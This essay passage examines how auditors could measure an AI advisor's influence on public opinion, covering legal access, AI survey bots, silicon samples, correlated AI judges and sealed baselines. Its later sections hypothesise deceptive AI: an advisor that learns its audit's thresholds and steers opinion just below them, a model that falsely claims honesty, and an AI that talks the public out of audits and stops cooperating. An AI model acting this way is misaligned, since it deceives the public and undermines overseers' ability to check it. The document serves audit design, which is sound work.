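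Critics say such arrangements give industry control over how researchers code their variables. González-Bailón and Lazer, who both worked on the project, strongly reject this in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), although they agree that companies have too much power over access to data. The critics respond in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's categories makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers mentioned the emergency measures.

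Reviewers checked Meta's code, so it seems too strong to say that Meta controlled what the variables meant. But they could only check the categories they were given. An AI company might give an auditor every conversation that its classifier had marked as political. If people mostly encountered arguments for a congestion charge while asking about parking, asthma or the school run, the classifier might not mark those conversations, and the auditor would miss most of the influence even though the data was accurate.

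### Research without the company's consent

Auditors can avoid these problems by collecting evidence through users instead. Each method has its own blind spot.

| Method | What the auditor can do with a chatbot | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser extension | Record answers as people see them, or alter them at random | Use in phone apps, and the hidden instructions behind an answer |
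| Settings that users control | Pay a random half of participants to turn off memory or change advisors | The effect of anything that has no setting |
| Donated data | Study months of real conversations that users have exported | People who refuse, and conversations they have deleted |
| Simulated accounts | Ask matched questions from accounts that differ in one respect | How real people respond, and how the advisor treats people with long histories |

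The extension is the most powerful of these because it restores researchers' ability to randomise. Piccardi and colleagues used one to reorder posts in people's X feeds and test whether seeing less partisan hostility changed how they felt about the other party. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, a commentary on that work by Tucker and Allen, notes that experiments on a platform's features usually need the platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get. Tucker had himself worked with a platform when he led the academics in the Meta project. Gauthier and colleagues relied on a setting instead for their X experiment, and PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that they deliberately avoided involving the company.

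For the congestion charge, an extension could randomly select half of the advisor's answers and add a sentence about the cost to commuters. If support fell among the people who read that sentence, the auditor would know that omitting it had affected support. The extension could not show why the advisor left out the cost, or whether the company had changed the model the week before. It also reaches only people who agree to install it, and they may be more curious about technology or more suspicious of it than most.

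Companies can obstruct independent work without meaning to. A website update can break a browser extension, and a redesign can remove the setting that an experiment depends on. Terms of use may forbid simulated accounts. Access can also lapse. Bagchi and colleagues could check the Meta experiment only because Meta had shared a separate dataset of links, which by 2024 it had not updated for two years. By then X and Reddit had also become less open, and according to Jackson there was no research partnership for the 2024 election.

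### What the law requires

By late 2026, a company's permission is no longer the only way to get access for an audit. The European Union has gone furthest, with the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, and the AI Act, which covers AI systems and models.

| Provision | What it requires or allows | Does it reach influence on opinion? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 37 | The largest platforms and search engines must assess systemic risks and pay for an independent audit every year | Where it harms civic discourse or elections |
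| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers can obtain data to study those risks | In the same cases |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans certain manipulative techniques | Where they distort a decision and significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Developers must document general-purpose models, and test the most powerful ones for systemic risks | Not by name |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers who sign its safety chapter must assess "harmful manipulation" | Where someone distorts beliefs strategically and on a large scale |

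Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the biases they found in AI-edited posts are legal because none of these rules covers them. Article 53 does not clearly oblige a developer to check whether its model nudges people's texts towards one side. They doubt that such a nudge would count as a systemic risk under either law, since biased text need not be false, illegal or discriminatory. The AI Act does treat systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, but a tool for polishing posts is not intended for that. The labelling rules for AI-written text also exempt text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

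The legal texts support much of this argument but not all of it. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but it has applied in stages since February 2025, beginning with the ban in Article 5. The duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and the EU has postponed those that cover voting to December 2027. The Act's definition of systemic risk is also broader than false or illegal content, as it includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole.

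However, that definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models. The researchers found directional bias in models with 8 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. A bias that small models share is hard to describe as a risk of high-impact capabilities, however many people it reaches.

Article 5 is no easier to apply to the congestion charge. It covers only subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An accidental slant may not count as such a technique. If the slant were deliberate, the regulator would still have to prove what people would have decided without it, and auditors find that counterfactual baseline hard to estimate.

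The Code of Practice comes closer, because its description of harmful manipulation mentions beliefs as well as behaviour and refers to large populations. Signatories are also expected to bring in independent evaluators in many cases. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Its wording fits an AI advisor used in a persuasion campaign better than one that gives slightly slanted answers to millions of ordinary questions.

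The Digital Services Act gives auditors the strongest position. Article 34 refers to negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes without requiring that the content be false or unlawful. Article 40 provides access to data for detecting and understanding risks, so researchers do not have to prove a risk before they get the data. Tsirtsis and colleagues may therefore be too pessimistic about a feature such as X's "Explain this post" when they say that researchers would first need to establish a causal link between biased text and effects on discourse or elections. Researchers who receive data must also commit to publishing their results, which removes a company's usual control over publication.

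The gaps are still serious for an AI advisor. These articles apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many uses of a chatbot do not obviously fit either category. A platform can ask to amend a data request that would expose trade secrets. Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but they cannot use it to make a company run an experiment, such as withholding the advisor from a random 1% of its customers. Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that the EU will enforce its rules against American companies, though in 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

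The AI Act gives its strongest inspection powers to the European Commission's AI Office, not to academics. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model, either itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. An evaluation could cover the model's internals, which browser extensions and donated conversations cannot reveal. The office would first need a reason to treat a slant on traffic policy as within its remit.

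American law offers less. Bagchi and colleagues hoped that a proposed federal law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would support independent audits of platforms. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. California's requires large developers to publish safety plans, including how they use outside assessors, and to report serious incidents. But it defines the relevant risks as catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage, and New York's law has a similar focus. An AI advisor could shift a whole state's opinion of congestion charges by six points without causing anything close to that level of harm.

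### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The proposal is part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, and neither company's announced commitment includes measuring how its chatbot affects users' opinions.

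An evaluator who works inside the company might hear about a new instruction on the day engineers add it, and could see what data exist without having to guess what to ask for. That would have helped with both the emergency measures and the network data in 2020. It would not by itself settle who pays the evaluator, who chooses the topics, or who decides what the public may read. The academics who worked with Meta had good arrangements for pay and publication, but Wagner still concluded that the company had set much of the agenda.

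Before an audit of influence on opinion begins, the company would have to agree to keep dated records, set aside a control group before each major launch, and tell the evaluator about every change to the model or its instructions without being asked. The evaluator could publish without the company's approval, apart from a short privacy and security review, and would list every request the company had refused. Readers could then at least see where the company had limited the audit.

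## What if the auditor needs AI to measure and to judge?

Even an evaluator with full access to the advisor's company would have more material than people can read. Scoring a million conversations that mention traffic, at one minute each, would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Auditors therefore use AI to score text. Some of the people they survey also use AI to answer. Either use can introduce errors into an audit, even if the company hides nothing.

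### Who answered the survey?

A survey measures public opinion only if the answers come from people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes online surveys while posing as a person. For each trial it received a new identity, including age, income, party and education, and it used its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers include to catch careless people and simple bots. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was an AI model, it always typed 17. It also declined almost every task that would have revealed it was an AI, such as reciting the Constitution.

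A few such agents could change which candidate leads in a close poll. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, and found that adding between 10 and 52 AI respondents would have put the other candidate ahead. So few are needed because a one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 is a lead of 16 people. Raising measured support for the congestion charge from 50% to 56% would take far more, since AI supporters would have to make up 12% of the sample.

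The same distortion could happen without anyone planning it. Suppose AI agents take surveys only to collect the payment, and 80% of them say they support the charge because their model leans that way. If their share of the sample grows from zero to 20% over two years, measured support rises from 50% to 56% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80%), although nobody has changed their mind. If the agents run on the advisor's own model, the rise will match the advisor's leaning, which would make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

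Experiments are vulnerable too. Westwood had the agent take part in a replication of a study that tested whether Americans are more willing to support a military strike on a country that isn't a democracy. The agent guessed the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, and its answers supported that hypothesis about 22 percentage points more strongly than people's had. AI participants in an experiment on the advisor might produce whatever effect the auditor seemed to expect.

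Westwood showed what an agent could do but didn't measure how many are at work. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for agents on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to find out how often real people fail. The five best tests together flagged only 2.4% of those people. Online, the same five flagged 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with the other platforms in between. Some of the flagged respondents were probably people who pasted text or looked up answers. But the flagged responses distorted the results. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the people tested in person did, and removing the flagged responses closed about three-quarters of the gap.

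Other researchers think the alarm is premature. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and has not let outsiders test its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members over time, and that Westwood never tested the harder task. The distinction is a good one, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an older problem, that much of what looks like a bot is a person abroad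 who fills in surveys for money.

The cost of running AI agents gives surveys some protection for now. One agent in the study by Zhang and colleagues passed all four of the tests it attempted, because its designer knew them in advance and could practise on the survey. Each run cost $6.23, while participants earned $1, so a fraudster seeking the payment would lose money. But a campaign that wanted 52 false respondents in a national poll would pay only about $324, plus whatever it took to get the accounts onto the panel.

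A genuine respondent can also hand in an AI's answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. People have less reason to use AI when a question takes one click. But an auditor who wants to know whether Maria understands the congestion charge will ask her to explain her view, and if she gets the explanation from the advisor, her answer will reflect the advisor's understanding instead of her own.

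Westwood recommends returning to face-to-face interviews or recruiting people by postal address. Interviews in people's homes would remove most of these problems but cost much more. People may also answer a stranger at the door differently from a web page. The auditor therefore has to run both methods side by side for a while, or the change of method will look like a change of opinion. An interviewer can confirm that an answer comes from Maria but may still not learn where she got it.

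### Simulating a public without the advisor

Some researchers deliberately replace survey respondents with AI. They describe a person to a language model, ask it to answer a survey as that person would, and repeat this for thousands of descriptions. The result is called a silicon sample. An auditor might hope to use one as the counterfactual baseline, by simulating a public that had never used the advisor.

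Some of the results are impressive. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3 was given the backgrounds of real participants in American election surveys, and its answers had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human data. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* mentions another in which models reproduced people's answers about as accurately as the same people did two weeks later. However, a correlation shows how well a simulation captures who tends to support what. The simulation could rank every group correctly and still overstate support for the charge by six points in all of them.

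*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that one line of research finds that silicon samples match overall figures, while another finds that they fail for individuals and for the distribution of answers. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* reports that simulated answers can be less varied than human ones. That would mislead an auditor looking for a loss of diversity, because a real population that had become more uniform might still look varied beside the simulation. Accuracy also differs between groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites work in Singapore that found simulations more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas.

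*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) proposes judging a silicon sample by its purpose, which might be to predict individual answers, reproduce the whole distribution, or preserve relationships such as the gap between young and old. Each of these tests compares simulated answers with real ones, so an auditor can't use them to check a simulation of a public that never had the advisor, for which no real answers exist.

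Testing simulations against the actual public can lead the auditor to choose a worse baseline. Suppose support would be 50% without the advisor, and the advisor has raised it to 56%. One model simulates a public at 50%. Another, which has absorbed the advisor's influence, simulates a public at 56%. The latest poll shows 56%, so the auditor rejects the first model and keeps the second. Using the second as the baseline, the auditor then finds that the advisor had no effect (56 − 56 = 0), when it actually raised support by 6 percentage points.

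A model can absorb that influence in two ways. It may have learned from posts by people the advisor had persuaded, in which case a model from another company will have the same fault. Or, if the auditor uses the advisor's own model, that model's leaning may show through the personas. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a comparison of language models with 60 American demographic groups. Telling a model to answer like a member of a group improved the match only modestly.

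The auditor could use a model trained only on text from before the launch, and check it against polls from that time. This avoids the circularity, but the model would have no information about later petrol prices or tram lines. Adding later news would help, but journalists may have written some of it with the advisor's assistance. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, an online comment on the wider problem, predicts that as AI and society grow together, it will become increasingly hard to work out what people would have valued without AI. Simulated people are more useful for tasks such as testing a questionnaire, where nobody mistakes them for evidence about the public.

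### Judges with the same blind spot

Even when the answers come from real people, the auditor needs someone to score what the advisor told those people. AI models already do much of this work. Two AI judges scored ChatGPT's slant in the Princeton audit, GPT-5.4 sorted Grok's claims about abortion, and Claude was used to grade Claude's output.

A second judge is valuable only if it makes different mistakes. Let q be the share of slanted answers that each judge misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always miss the same ones. Then:

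P(both miss) = q² + ρ × q(1 − q)

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help, because they may make the same mistakes. If two judges each miss 20%, the share missed by both is 4% when their errors are independent, 12% when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1. The table assumes that the judges succeed or fail together on a share ρ of the answers and make independent mistakes on the rest.

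| Number of judges | All miss, independent errors | All miss, correlation 0.5 | All miss, correlation 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 10.0% | 20% |

Tests with exam-style questions suggest that models share many errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had picked among them at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

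More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

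Using AI judges from different companies protects against shared errors less than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models from different companies gave almost identical wrong answers, including a pair from Google and Writer with no publicly known connection. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so an auditor who uses the best model from each company may get much the same judgments from all of them.

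The auditor can't put these figures straight into the formula, because the 87% measures how often models agree when they are wrong, while ρ depends on whether they are wrong on the same questions. Judging political slant may also differ from answering exam questions. The auditor therefore has to measure ρ on the task itself. If people identify 1,000 slanted answers, each of two AI judges misses 200 of them, and 120 of those are the same for both, then ρ is 0.5. A cruder method can be a better second judge than another top model. Suppose counting loaded phrases misses 30% of slanted answers, but its errors are independent of the first judge's. Together they miss 6%, half the 12% that the two AI judges both miss.

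Errors that favour one side do the most damage. Suppose 300 of the advisor's answers favour the congestion charge, 200 oppose it and 500 are neutral. If an AI judge has the same bias as the advisor, it might label 100 of the favourable answers neutral. It would then count 200 answers on each side and report that they are balanced. Collecting more answers would not correct this error.

### Planting a known shift

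An auditor can test an analysis by hiding a known shift in the data and checking whether the analysis finds it. A separate team makes 100 copies of real survey records and, in each copy, shuffles the labels marking who used the advisor, which removes any true difference between users and non-users. In half the copies, the team then changes enough answers to raise support among those labelled as users by two points. The auditors analyse all the copies without knowing which were altered. If they report a shift in 40 of the 50 altered copies and 3 of the 50 unaltered ones, they detect 80% of shifts of this size and raise a false alarm 6% of the time.

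The same trick works for text. Suppose the team hides 100 slanted answers among the advisor's own, and the AI judges find 80 of them. The judges seem to find four in five slanted answers, so if they also correctly flag 40 of the advisor's own answers, the advisor probably produced about 50 slanted answers in all.

That estimate assumes that real slant is as easy to find as planted slant, which may not be true. People write slanted examples according to their idea of slant, and an AI model asked to write them may produce just the kind that AI judges recognise. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a similar warning about the behaviours they planted in models. A planted shift in the records also tests only what happens after the data arrive, so the auditors could pass even if AI agents had answered every survey. To test the whole process, they would have to give consenting volunteers a version of the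 advisor with a known leaning, as Kalla did for eight weeks, and check whether a routine audit detected it.

### When the auditors have changed too

Somebody has to decide what counts as slant, and no auditor can do that from personal knowledge alone. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that people can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that someone else has that evidence. Experts depend on one another in the same way. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

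An auditor relies on economists, engineers and doctors to say what a fair account of the congestion charge would include. That is sensible as long as these experts reach their views separately and correct one another. If they and the reviewers of their papers all consult the same AI advisor, the auditor will hear many opinions that come from one source.

This could happen without anyone being gullible. An advisor that is right about things people can check, such as tram times and tax forms, gives them a reason to trust it on things they can't. Some alignment researchers add that persuasion is easier to train than correct explanation, because anyone can report whether an argument convinced them, but it may take an expert to judge whether it was right. Others answer that fears of mass persuasion have often been exaggerated, and that people can recognize a seductive argument by thinking it through.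 That is more reassuring about sudden conversions than about professional standards, which can shift a little each year as new staff learn the job from colleagues and from the advisor.

Sealed baselines can reveal a shift in the auditors' standards. In 2026, the auditors score 200 of the advisor's answers from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. They also write down what a complete answer would mention and how large a slant would be cause for concern. They deposit the file with a national archive and publish its digital fingerprint, so that any change to the file can be detected. In 2031, new auditors score the same 200 answers without seeing the old scores. Since the answers are the same, a change in the average from 0.56 to 0.51 would mean that the auditors' standards have moved.

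The comparison does not show which auditors were right. New studies may have found that commuters lose less than people feared, in which case the later auditors are better informed, and holding the advisor to the 2026 standard would penalise it for being up to date. Or the advisor may have played down the commuters' losses for five years, until leaving them out seemed normal. The later auditors are then in Maria's position, and have to ask whether they learned something or the advisor steered them. The sealed file also covers only questions that somebody thought of in 2026.

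People who don't use the advisor could also score the answers. If they see more slant than auditors who use it every day, that is a warning. But they read newspapers and textbooks written with its help, so the contrast fades, as it does with a long-term control group. By 2031, anyone who still avoids AI may also distrust it on principle and find slant everywhere.

### Asking the AI what it knows

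A very capable advisor might be the best source of evidence about its own influence, if people could get it to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why that is difficult. In its example, an AI predicts what cameras will show and chooses actions that lead to good-looking pictures. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The AI's predictions may account for the tampering, but its operators see only the pictures.

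The operators could train the AI to answer questions, using cases where they know the truth. But a system that reports what the AI knows would score perfectly, and so would one that reports what a person watching the screen would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera footage misleads people, and the operators can't train on those cases because they would mark the answers wrongly. Asking the system whether it is honest doesn't help. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical model of the second kind that, when asked whether it is now completely honest, says yes because that is what the questioner is most likely to believe.

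The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, offered prizes for solutions. One idea was to try to favour honest systems by rewarding those whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. The Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a dishonest system uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the pictures. Its answers would vary a great deal without reporting what the AI knew.

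In an audit of opinion, the equivalent is an AI trained on human auditors' verdicts. It might learn to recognise steering, or it might only learn to predict what those auditors would call steering. An AI that only predicted their verdicts would save them a lot of reading, but it would miss whatever they miss, and if their standards had drifted, its verdicts would too.

Opinion is in one way harder to inspect than a room with cameras. A tampered camera shows something false, and someone could check by walking into the room. If the AI advisor has changed people's minds, a poll can report their new opinion correctly without showing how they came to hold it.

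### An advisor that knows the test

Advance knowledge of a test can make it much easier to evade. The tests used by Zhang and colleagues missed an agent whose designers had seen the survey, but caught all six agents whose designers had not.

An advisor could learn about its audit if the auditors ask it to improve the questionnaire or fix their code, or if their published methods end up in its training text. It might also infer the purpose from the questions, as Westwood's agent did with the study of military strikes.

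Suppose an advisor is trying to raise support for the congestion charge, a case that is so far hypothetical. The regulator steps in if support among users rises by two points more in a year than it otherwise would have. Leaving sampling error aside, an advisor that adds 1.5 points a year would never reach that threshold, yet it would add 12 points in eight years. Measuring the total change since a sealed baseline would expose it in the second year. An advisor that knew this could stop just short of a total of two points. The audit would then have limited the damage without detecting the advisor, and a shift of that size can still decide a referendum.

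Secrecy works better against broad steering than narrow steering. If the auditors test 100 topics drawn by lot from a list of 1,000, an advisor that pushes on 20 of the topics has about a 12% chance of escaping notice, even if the test catches all steering on the topics drawn. An advisor that pushes only on congestion charges has a 90% chance. The auditors can include the most important topics in every test, such as those on the next ballot, but those are also the easiest to predict. They would also have to keep the test plan from the advisor itself, which gets harder as companies build AI into email, spreadsheets and survey software.

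### Who can call off the audit?

The AI that carries out whatever the public prefers would also follow the public's view on whether to cooperate with audits. Audits cost money, delay improvements and need volunteers to go without a useful tool. Suppose 60% of people support them at first. Over several years, people ask the AI whether the audits are worth it. It accurately lists these drawbacks and adds that no audit has found anything. Support falls to 45%, and the AI stops cooperating. People would then need an audit to find out whether they had sensibly judged the audits a waste of money or the AI had talked them out of their only means of checking it.

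A country could decide in advance that the audits will continue whatever the polls show, much as constitutions protect elections from a temporary majority. On this one point, the AI would obey an earlier public over the present one. The reason for doing this is similar to the reason for asking Maria in January whether she would welcome a change of mind. But it could also keep a useless audit going against people's considered judgement.

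A compromise would let the public end the audits, but only after a delay of a few years and a final round that used face-to-face interviews, the sealed baseline and some auditors who did not use the AI. This rule has to be adopted early, because people who already see no need for audits are unlikely to vote to make them harder to abolish.
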